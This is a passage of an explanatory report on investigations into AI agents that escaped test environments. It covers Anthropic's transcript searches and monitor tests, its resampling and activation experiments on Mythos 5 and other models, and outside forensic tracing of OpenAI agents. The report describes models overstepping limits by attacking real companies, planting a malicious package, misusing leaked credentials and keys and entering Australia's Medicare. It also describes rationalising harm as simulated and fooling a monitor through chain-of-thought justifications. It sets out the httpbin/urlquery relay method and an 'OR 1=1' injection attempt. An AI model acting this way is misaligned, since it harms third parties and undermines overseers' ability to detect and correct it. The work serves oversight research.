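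The reader also had to get through long transcripts in which the misconduct came late. The seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent its first 1,807 actions attacking its intended target. It found the real company at about action 1,816 of 2,074.

The 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched may not include every incident involving its models. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. Anthropic does not count this incident among the four that its search found again, and plans to assess it separately. The most likely explanation is that the institute ran the test and kept the transcripts. If so, a developer's search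 of its own archive can miss incidents in tests run by others.

### What four out of four can prove

A search that finds four known incidents out of four appears to have a perfect record, but four is a small number. Suppose that the search has the same chance, p, of detecting each incident, and that detecting one does not affect the chance of detecting another. The chance of detecting all four is then p⁴. The lower limit for p, at 95% confidence, is the value for which that chance is only 5%:

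p = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

A search that missed slightly more than half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Counting the seven runs separately raises the lower limit on the share of incidents the search finds to 65%. That figure is too high because it treats the runs as independent. Four of them involved attacks on the same company by much the same method, so a search that caught one would probably catch the others.

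Anthropic's search found no new incidents. This makes it unlikely that the transcripts it searched contain many more incidents like the known ones, but it is much weaker evidence that they contain none. With a detection rate of 47%, the search would miss a single unknown incident 53% of the time, but it would miss all of five such incidents only about 4% of the time.

The four incidents were not a fair test of the search, although both calculations treat them as one. Anthropic knew about all four when it designed the search. They all came from one partner's exercises and involved a model reaching the open internet from a test that was meant to be closed. The search might detect nearly all incidents of that kind but almost none of some other kind.

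A fairer test would use incidents unknown to the people who designed the search. One team could write 50 realistic transcripts showing various kinds of misconduct and hide them in the archive before another team searched it. If the search found all 50, the lower limit for those kinds of incident would rise to 94%.

Investigators could also check the selection of transcripts against a separate record, as the METR and Redwood investigators did with the agents' message board at OpenAI. Here they could use a test environment's network logs. If those logs still exist, they list the environment's connections to the outside world, even where nobody saved the matching transcript.

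METR may be able to try this at Anthropic. The two organisations have agreed on an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI set in July, although Anthropic, like OpenAI, invited its investigators. Before the investigation started, preparing transcripts for METR had already turned up the batch that Anthropic had missed.

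### When a monitor reads the chain of thought

The wider search used one model to judge the conduct of others, and Anthropic's tests of its monitors show how this can go wrong. The company ran several monitors over the three incidents it had found in July to see which monitors would have raised an alarm. One was its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run and consists of Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to look for sabotage and unusually reckless conduct, followed by a second filter. The company also tested two safeguards from its commercial products.

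| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have caught the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |
| "Auto mode" in Claude Code, which checks an agent's actions before they run | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
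| Classifiers that block hacking with the released models | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |

The offline monitor treated the attack as permitted because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that it was working in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, which contained this justification, and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of actions flagged rose to about 50%.

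In the research model's run, by contrast, the monitor raised no flag on the user's messages, the tool calls or the tool results. It would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm it had done and written about it in its chain of thought. Anthropic suggests that the harm may be hard to recognise from the rest of the transcript. A search that always removed the chain of thought would therefore catch the Mythos 5 incident but miss this one. The monitor could instead read every transcript twice, with and without the chain of thought, and send a person any transcript it flagged on either reading. That would roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms.

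How many more is uncertain, because Anthropic does not say how often the monitor flags actions in a harmless exercise once the chain of thought is removed. The commands for attacking a real company can be identical to those for attacking a fictional one, so a monitor given only the commands might flag half the actions in every legitimate hacking test. In that case, the rise from 1% to 50% would mean only that the monitor could recognise the hacking that the exercise was meant to involve.

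The classifiers in the last row of the table have this problem. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, before the model had done anything wrong, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic leaves them out of its cybersecurity tests because they would flag so much. Since July the company has built monitors that stop a run when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, and it reports that they reliably catch the conduct in the incidents. Anthropic developed them in response to those incidents, so this is weak evidence of how they would handle a new one.

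Claude found the Mythos 5 run again in the search of 9.2 million transcripts, so that review worked better on this transcript than the offline monitor did. But Anthropic already knew about the run and what was wrong with it. If another model had argued as convincingly that its targets were not real, Claude could have read that transcript and failed to flag it.

### OpenAI's wider review and the delay in telling Australia

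OpenAI said on 28 July that it was reviewing "broader activity from our models" as well as the Hugging Face break-in. Three days later, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the company had found other cases in which agents escaped containment. One source described these escapes as limited and said that nobody thought the agents had left OpenAI's network. Reuters could not establish how many cases there were or when they happened. According to the same people, the company was going through logs from earlier in 2026 with help from outside specialists.

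In mid-August OpenAI learned of a case that extended well outside its own network. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into Medicare, the public health programme that nearly everyone in Australia uses, and accessed data that included non-public information. The intrusion took place in June, according to *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting.

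OpenAI was slow to pass this on, writing to Australia nearly four weeks after it learned of the intrusion. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the company first emailed a public address on 10 September, and that the email took another five days to reach the department responsible for cyber security. OpenAI said nothing in public until Albanese had told reporters, and it apologised on 28 September. Anthropic had written to its victims three days after identifying the July incidents, although it could not immediately reach one of them. OpenAI may have needed some of the time to work out what the agents had taken, but it has since acknowledged that it should have responded better.

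A delay like this can destroy evidence, because the victim's logs keep expiring while the developer investigates. If an organisation keeps its access logs for 90 days, then by 15 September it has deleted everything from before 17 June, so it can no longer check the developer's account of an intrusion in early June against its own records. A developer that finds a possible victim could reduce this risk by first sending a short request to preserve logs and explaining the details later.

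OpenAI's progress reporting also obscured the case. On 9 September, the day before the email to Australia, Reuters quoted the company as saying it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That would have been accurate if the Medicare intrusion was smaller, but OpenAI had known about the intrusion for more than three weeks, and readers could not have inferred from the statement that it existed. Anthropic's report of no further case "of similar or worse severity" has the same weakness, because Anthropic chose the threshold and gave no count of the cases below it. Anthropic has at least disclosed that a separate check of recent internal tests found models using several misconfigurations, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere.

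In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said it was prioritizing cases by the type and severity of their impact on third parties, while also examining lesser abuse such as "spam-like activity". That order is reasonable given the large backlog and the potential victims waiting to hear. But it requires someone to estimate a case's severity from a first look, and a first look at the Mythos 5 transcript would have completely misled Anthropic's monitor.

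Meanwhile, outsiders were finding activity that OpenAI had not made public. Reuters reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups and reported on 9 September that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more websites for unauthorised communication. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found that agents had searched the web for exposed API keys, the codes that let one program use another's service. According to Fortune (2026), the agents then used such keys to collect data from the FBI's crime statistics site. The data was meant to be public, so the keys probably revealed no secrets, but the agents had no right to use them. An author of an earlier outside report told Fortune that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period that report covered. As with Anthropic's missed batch, the first search had been too narrow.

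Some OpenAI employees may already have known about one of these incidents, in which agents turned a public site called DseWiki into a makeshift message board. According to Gizmodo, researchers found in public server logs that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. Gizmodo also cites a Reuters report, based on four anonymous sources, that some OpenAI researchers knew about the message board and wanted to investigate it, but that colleagues, including some in the legal department, suppressed the effort. OpenAI says the claim about its legal team is false and that Reuters and the researchers refused to show it the findings before publication.

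The server logs are the strongest evidence in this story, but they prove little about what OpenAI knew. A logged visit shows that someone opened a page, but not whether that person recognised the messages as the work of OpenAI's agents or told anyone else. Internal emails and the visitors' own accounts could settle this, but OpenAI controls most of that evidence. The story is plausible partly because some OpenAI staff had also known about the message board on Artifactory, and the warning had not reached the right people.

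### What the public traces preserved

The most detailed outside reconstruction came from Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours tracing what OpenAI's agents did between March and September, using only publicly available data. They concluded that the agents' original task was to research public health and other statistics, possibly as part of a test. The agents seem to have had a tool that could fetch web pages but could not do everything a browser can, and when they had trouble getting data, they used other people's services to get around the restriction.

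One method combined two of these services. Httpbin, which developers use to test web software, can turn the contents of a specially written link into a web page. Urlquery opens links in a browser and publishes a report of what happened, so that people can check whether a site is safe. An agent would write a small program that requested data from a website, put the program in an httpbin link, and submit the link to urlquery. Urlquery's browser opened the page and ran the program, which copied the data into something that urlquery records, such as the page's title. The agent then read the data in the report.

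In one case, the agent targeted a test version of the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which publishes the country's health statistics. The agent's program downloaded a spreadsheet of monthly prescription figures, opened its seventh worksheet, and averaged 12 values for each row that met certain conditions. It displayed the results after the word "DONE" and also sent them in pieces to another website. As far as Majid and colleagues know, the spreadsheet was public.

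The agents left good evidence here because they could read their results only if urlquery published them, which meant anyone else could read them too. Web archives had also kept copies of some of the agents' requests. Majid and colleagues link to individual reports and archived requests, so readers can check much of the work. However, Smalley notes that no outside expert had confirmed the findings by 1 October.

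Some of the archived requests look like the early stages of an attack. Agents asked a climate data site, Climate Reanalyzer, for files that can reveal a website's source code. On 17 June, agents tried to make a US Department of Education database return more than it should. A normal request specifies one state by its number, such as 1, but the agents added "OR 1=1". If the database treats this as part of its instructions, it looks for records where the state is 1 or where 1 equals 1, so every record matches. Transluce, an AI research group, had already reported this attempt. Majid and colleagues found no sign that it or the requests to Climate Reanalyzer had worked.

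Some of the news coverage blurred this distinction between trying to access data and succeeding. Smalley writes that the agents accessed data from 55 websites, while The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) says that they probed 55. The full report describes the agents as probing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. It describes successful access mainly to test versions of websites, and only some of those requests returned data. A public record of a request is strong evidence that someone made it, but it may contain nothing about the reply.

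Other traces had disappeared or were inaccessible. Agents opened private accounts on urlquery, created temporary email addresses, and retrieved data through ntfy, a service that sends notifications to phones and computers. A DseWiki administrator had deleted a page where an agent asked for help with the Australian prescription data, and investigators could read it only because someone had saved a copy. Majid and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out, from public information alone, that the agents reached sensitive data.

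The gaps probably aren't random. An agent that used a public urlquery report left a complete record of its program and results, while one that used a private account may have left nothing for outsiders to find. If agents were more likely to use private accounts for data they were not supposed to have, the surviving records would make the activity look more innocent than it was. But agents might equally have preferred private accounts for their extra features, in which case the missing records would resemble the surviving ones. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

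It is also unclear whether the agents meant to hide. Pippa Thompson, one of Asymmetric's founders, told the Financial Times that the agents were possibly using the tools deliberately "to cover their tracks". But according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the company could not establish whether the concealment was intentional or a side effect of the restrictions in a test. The agents could have had practical reasons for using these methods. An agent that cannot open a browser has a reason to borrow one, and an agent that needs an account needs an email address. OpenAI said that most of the activity consisted of "routine research tasks", which suggests that it accepts the agents were its own.

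Other organisations have records that could fill some of the gaps. The operators of urlquery and ntfy may have kept details of private accounts and messages. The targeted websites have their own access logs, and the SEC has already said that the agents accessed no private information from it. Those logs are harder to use than they would be after a direct attack, because they show urlquery's browser as the visitor when an agent worked through urlquery. An administrator would have seen what looked like a security scan, with no sign of OpenAI.

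Only OpenAI is likely to have the agents' instructions, tool calls and chains of thought together. Zainab Ali Majid, another of Asymmetric's founders, made a similar point in the reporting that Antena 3 summarises, saying that OpenAI has the main access to the agents' reasoning, while the victims have some records of their own. Events in Australia show how much that access can matter. Majid and colleagues found agents collecting health data there that they believed to be public, but the intrusion for which OpenAI apologised also involved non-public files. The two accounts may concern different systems. If they overlap, an investigator limited to public traces would have found the agents and identified the country, but missed the non-public files, which were the most serious part of the intrusion.

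## Model internals and action records in Anthropic's incident analysis

For each incident in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had the model's instructions, tool calls and chain of thought, and it still had the model itself. Outsiders tracing OpenAI's agents lacked this evidence. Even so, Anthropic drew a conclusion from it in July 2026 and withdrew that conclusion six weeks later.

On 30 July, Anthropic explained the incidents largely by what the models believed. Its instructions to them had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Mythos 5 and the internal research model had mostly written about the systems they attacked as if they were simulated, and Anthropic accepted that this was what they believed. It classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is a mismatch between a model's conduct and what its developers intend.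 According to a critic's list that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company also wrote to Congress blaming the misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. It had wanted to disclose quickly, which limited its first analysis. It now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

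The record of what the models did had hardly changed. A day after publishing the new analysis, Anthropic corrected two details. PyPI had removed the malicious package in under an hour, not 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several. Timestamps and access records can establish details like these, but not whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were fake. Anthropic used four methods to investigate that question.

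### Reading the actions and the reasoning

Anthropic relied most on reading each transcript in order and comparing every action with the reasoning before it. In the Mythos 5 run, which contains about 1,880 actions, the model found a document in the test environment indicating that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. The model decided to publish malicious code under the package's name and wait for the employee's machine to install it.

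The model had reached the real internet by action 30 and settled on this plan by action 69. It spent most of the next 1,300 actions trying to get a PyPI account. It tried many email providers, searched for a phone number to register with, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. The 15 outside systems that installed the package probably all belonged to security companies that check new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

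This sequence is evidence of recklessness whatever the model believed. As Anthropic points out, a hacking exercise is unlikely to require a search for cryptocurrency. Actions can also count in a model's favour. After its first attempt to abandon its task failed, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried seven more times. These attempts are evidence, independent of the model's own account, that it tried to stop. They are a large part of why Anthropic is less concerned about this incident, though it has examined the incident only briefly.

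The reasoning is harder to interpret. At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". Before the next action, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Anthropic had reported in July that the model thought so because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the websites' identities, and because it took the date, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged the environment.

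Anthropic then tested whether Mythos 5 could have interpreted the evidence correctly. It showed separate instances of the model each tool output from the run in isolation and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. They judged 79% to be real. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases (1%), treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the remaining 27%. The 1% must refer to a smaller set than the 1,880 actions, because three out of 1,880 would be 0.16%.

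Mythos 5 could therefore recognise most of the evidence for what it was. But the gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates its bias, because the separate instances had not read the false instruction that there was no internet access. Anthropic also asked them directly, while the reasoning in the run was spontaneous. A fairer test would be to show each instance the original instructions along with the output. If the figure stayed near 79%, the bias must have built up during the run. If the figure fell close to 1%, the instructions would account for most of the bias.

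The internal research model looks better than Mythos 5 on this measure. After its target shut down, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence from this period as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. A separate instance judged 66% to be real. Anthropic attributes part of the difference between the two models to the choice of period, since the research model was debating whether the internet was real at the time.

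### Asking the model afterwards

To ask the model follow-up questions, Anthropic cut a transcript off at a chosen point, added a message from a human and sampled the model's reply, as if someone had interrupted the run. No one had, so the reply is new text rather than a memory of what happened.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged this in about 88% of replies. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. Anthropic interprets the early figure as a sign that the model knowingly took potentially harmful actions, and the decline as a sign that the growing transcript biased its judgement.

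The replies also changed when the software compacted the transcript, replacing earlier text with a shorter version so that the model could continue. The share fell to near zero after the first compaction, at about action 870, and jumped to about 40% after the second, at about action 1,690. The internet was real throughout the run, but the replies seem to have depended heavily on which text was in the model's context. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single belief that the model held during the whole run.

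The share of replies acknowledging possible harm also rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the reply as a private note that operators would not read. Some replies contradicted each other. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% when asked why it was going ahead. Across all the replies that conceded some risk, the same challenge led the model to withdraw the concession in 56% of cases and to stop or limit its actions in 7%. The model had received an objection but no new evidence, so its second answer looks like an attempt to remove the objection.

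Questions can also lead a model towards a confession. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of replies that it had permission to access the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not. Anthropic told the research model that it had treated evidence of a simulation as decisive and explained away evidence to the contrary, then asked whether this was biased. Every reply conceded at least part of the point, and 28% also concluded that the environment was real. The criticisms seem justified, but both questions supplied the criticism that the model accepted. The concessions would be stronger evidence if the same models rejected the criticism in equally leading questions about runs in which they had weighed the evidence fairly.

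### Changing the transcript and running it again

Anthropic used resampling to test whether a stated belief affects what a model does. Another AI model judged whether the model still took the harmful action in each rerun. When a rerun lasted several steps, a Claude model simulated the tool outputs.

In reruns with Mythos 5, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, or evidence that it was fake. It did so at two points, first when the model was only exploring and later just before it committed to the upload. At the later point, evidence of a real internet made the model more likely to write that its target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. The share of reruns in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%.

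| Model | Edit to the transcript | Conduct in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | None | Acted outside the test in about 45% |
| | Evidence that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica | 0% by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated way to upload |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | None | Acted against the company's site in 69% |
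| | A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| | A banner on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
| | A message in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model, on recognising a real company | None | Stopped the attack within 10 steps in 5.5% |
| | A fictitious company name | 0% |

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were fake, raising its doubts from 11% to 88% should have made it attack less often. The attacks did not become less frequent, which seriously weakens the July explanation. But Mythos 5 was not wholly indifferent to whether its targets were real, because the single unambiguous line stopped it from using the original route. Its conduct changed somewhere between "this may be real" and "this is certainly real". Real systems seldom carry a notice that they are not replicas, so the line works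 more like an instruction than like the evidence the model met during the run.

The model was also more likely to stop if it had just read a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When Anthropic inserted this reminder, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this momentum and saw the same pattern in the other two models it tested. Mythos 5 may therefore have continued partly because it had already started, and a model is unlikely to give that explanation in its chain of thought.

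Opus 4.7 had already recognised the company as real, so further proof had little effect on its conduct, which depended on whether it thought it had permission. The role of permission is the more useful finding for developers because none of the original instructions specified which systems were in scope.

The reruns also undermined one of Anthropic's more hopeful conclusions from July. At action 1,238, the research model had recognised a real company and stopped its attack without prompting, which Anthropic took as grounds for cautious optimism about its newer models. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within 10 steps only 5.5% of the time. The log correctly recorded that the model stopped, but a single run is poor evidence of how often it would.

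Even if the model had a 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of 10 steps, it is unclear how long the attack would have continued. If those chances were independent, the model would have had about a 49% chance (1 − 0.945¹²) of stopping within another 120 steps. If a model that has continued once is more likely to continue again, the attack could have lasted much longer. Anthropic raises both possibilities and doesn't know which is more likely.

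Another edit gave the research model a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun with this command, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The lack of such a command had therefore contributed to the attack, and no log of the original run could have shown this.

Anthropic acknowledges that the made-up outputs may not match the original environment. The reruns also start partway through a transcript. If the model was already acting harmfully by that point, some of its later conduct may be a continuation of that behavior. These weaknesses affect comparisons between the edited and unedited versions less than they affect absolute rates, because they apply to both versions.

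### How far the chain of thought explains the conduct

A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the model's actual reasons for acting. It can be unfaithful by leaving reasons out or by giving reasons that made no difference to the action. Anthropic cites tests in the Mythos 5 system card (its published safety report on the model) and 2026 work by Betley and colleagues as evidence that models do not always write down everything they are thinking. The effect of labelling a reply private also suggests this, although it concerns answers to questions rather than the reasoning in the original run.

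The reruns provide evidence on whether the model's written reasons affected its actions. Anthropic wrote the opening of the research model's reasoning for it, a technique called prefilling. The model stopped its attack in every rerun when the opening said the environment was real, and in none when it said the internet was simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%, so adding any text seems to have had some effect, but far less than saying the environment was real.

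Written reasoning can therefore control what this model does next. With Mythos 5, however, evidence that changed what the model wrote about its situation barely changed its actions. The two experiments aren't equivalent, because an inserted statement of fact is firmer than a model's own remark that something may be real. A direct comparison would prefill both models with the same sentences. Still, the results show why an investigator needs to know whether a particular model's reasoning affected a particular action, and why a general verdict on chains of thought would be little use.

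Anthropic still trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It concedes that both depend on a model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly. When investigators look into biased reasoning, they are partly trying to find out whether the model knows why it acted.

### Reading the activations

Activations don't depend on what a model reports, but they are unlabelled numbers that someone has to interpret. Anthropic used two tools to do this.

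The template lens, or T-lens, compares a model's activations with the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. For "perhaps", that average is a rough template for the model's state just before the word appears. An investigator can measure how closely the activation at each token in a transcript matches the template. A close match in a confident sentence may be a sign of uncertainty that the text doesn't express.

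A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of prose. An autoencoder is trained to compress its input and then rebuild it from the compressed version, which in an NLA is ordinary language. This text is much easier to read than a score, but Anthropic warns that NLAs can invent things. Anthropic treats a concept as meaningfully present when both tools indicate it.

In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, T-lens signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in matched control sentences. Most of these signals would have appeared anyway, so no single one can be identified as a moment of hidden doubt. The excess could also have arisen because "probably" is a natural word in a sentence that draws a conclusion from evidence. The comparison is only informative if the control sentences were drawing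 conclusions too.

Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) carried an NLA signal meaning "this is real", although nothing in the surrounding text raised that possibility. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe and entered a well-known test card number. The NLA described the agent as having just confirmed that a real Stripe page had loaded.

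This could mean that the model registered the page as real while writing the opposite. But it could also have registered that the page looked exactly like Stripe's while still thinking it was a good copy. The action fits the written belief, since test card numbers are for trial payments and a live checkout refuses them. Running the NLA on transcripts from tests that really were simulated would be one way to separate these explanations. If the signal also appeared in about 19% of those actions, it would not be evidence of what Mythos 5 knew.

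Anthropic also applied NLAs to the follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. It ran the tool five times on each answer and counted an answer only if at least three runs found signs of rationalisation across at least 10 tokens. Of 2,430 answers, 103 (4%) met that threshold. One explanation described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the tool may only have described the text, because the model was arguing that its situation was simulated and probably would have continued.

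The tools found less in the research model's case. At one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real, NLAs gave a consistent signal that it was constructing reasons to continue. Otherwise, Anthropic found no sign in the original run that the model was withholding doubts or privately treating the environment as real.

In a separate test, Anthropic asked this model whether it would go ahead if it knew that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 answers but continued anyway in 210 of those, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a stable rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and treats this as support for the tool. But only 15 of the 225 answers here ended in stopping. If those 15 were the whole comparison, and signals were as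 common in them as in the 210, there would be about a 48% chance of finding none, so their absence would be very weak evidence for the tool.

Anthropic says the internal evidence on Mythos 5 is inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It gives this evidence some weight because the answers to the follow-up questions agree with it. The company also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Anthropic has good grounds for withdrawing the claim that the model sincerely believed in the simulation, but it is well short of showing that the model lied and doesn't claim to have shown it.

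### Recorded events and recomputed activations

A runtime writes an action log entry at the time of the event. If nobody alters the entry, it remains evidence of that event even after the developer has deleted the model. The original activation values, by contrast, are normally lost. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes that investigators collect the evidence that disappears fastest first, starting with activations, because the next request, or even the same one, may overwrite them. With current tools, investigators can usually recover activations only if someone set up recording before the incident.

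Anthropic does not say how it obtained the activations it analyzed. It very probably recomputed them by running the stored transcripts through the preserved weights. If so, the T-lens and NLA results are new measurements, made months after some of the runs.

Recomputed activations can be very close to the originals, because a model that reads the same tokens with the same weights produces the same activations, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The only random step is the software's choice of each next token, and the transcript already records those choices. Resampling lacks this constraint because the model writes new text from the chosen point onwards.

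However, the recomputation is accurate only if the investigator has all the text that was in the model's context at that moment, including the standing instructions, tool outputs and earlier reasoning. The software compacted the Mythos 5 run twice, so the full transcript differs from the text in the model's context at action 1,700. The investigator therefore also needs the compacted versions, which are available only if someone saved them.

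The investigator also needs to examine the same version of the model that ran during the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a provider may update or retire a model before the investigation. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties conduct to the exact model, settings and stored data that produced it. Anthropic can check its own weights, but outsiders currently have to trust that it measured the same model that carried out the attack.

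Even if investigators recompute the activations perfectly, the interpretation remains uncertain. Anthropic ran its NLA five times on each follow-up answer because the explanations vary, and a better tool might explain the same activations differently. If a developer keeps the weights and the full text, investigators can get better evidence from the model's internals as tools improve, but they can't recover details that a log didn't record at the time.

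A model's internals can't replace the log as evidence of what happened. If a tool falsely reported that the PyPI upload had succeeded, the model's activations could reflect a successful upload even though no package had reached the registry. A model may also represent an attack in detail without carrying it out. To establish that 15 systems installed the package, an investigator needs records from PyPI, from those systems or from the collection point where the stolen data arrived.

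Investigators cannot tell from a log what would have happened under other conditions, such as whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if the instructions had listed the permitted systems, or whether the research model would have attacked if it could have quit. They can estimate the answers by rerunning the model if it is still available, which is why OpenAI's decision to lock away its research model seriously hampered the METR and Redwood investigators. These estimates describe a tendency under conditions that the investigator chose. They help to explain an attack and prevent another, but they are not evidence of further misconduct. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating the results of any examination of model internals as indicators, not as automatic proof of cause.

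### From one run to a model's tendencies

Single transcripts are weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so less often, Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic expects these rates to be higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the AI system running the exercise tries to draw out bad conduct.

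In every harmful run, the model had correctly described some part of the situation as fake, so the 31% can't be read as the share of real situations in which Opus 5 would do the same. A more realistic simulation can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Anthropic still finds the conduct concerning, because a model that is willing to do harm in simulations may mistake a real situation for one.

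The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off in a set of runs with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%). The tasks and definitions differ from those in Anthropic's simulation, so the gap between 21% and 82% doesn't show that either figure is wrong. The institute's count is valuable because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong.

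Anthropic searched the models' training records for a cause. It found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 had excused reckless, dishonest or destructive conduct by calling the environment simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks where a fault made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The rate fell during training, so the records do not show that training rewarded this behavior.

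Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included a few early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued with a broader set of such exercises. The copy averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The result indicates that more of this training would probably have helped, but it doesn't explain where the bias came from. Anthropic says it found no single root cause.

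### METR's investigation

Nearly all of this evidence about Anthropic's models comes from Anthropic itself, which used AI models to classify much of it. The company designed the classifiers and read flagged outputs, but could not check every result by hand. It has published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the model's actions and reasoning, but they can't reproduce the reruns or activation measurements without access to the model.

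METR may be able to repeat some of these experiments. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review that would give METR all the transcripts and let it sample from the relevant models. That access would let METR ask follow-up questions and do reruns, but not read activations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* notes that the two sides can extend the eight-week agreement. The agreement also covers the Opus 4.6 incident, on which Anthropic has not yet run the same experiments.

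METR does not appear to have published findings from the inquiry into the hacking incidents by 5 November, but two of its other publications on Anthropic are easy to mistake for them. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of a company risk report from August. They worked from that report alone, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, although it redacted nothing. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that investigation as separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

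## Benchmark logs reread for cheating and errors

Outsiders can check benchmarks more easily than they can check Anthropic's experiments. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, such as the ExploitGym test behind the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers who run benchmarks log each run to score it, but have usually published only the scores. Some now reread the logs to learn how the agents got those scores.

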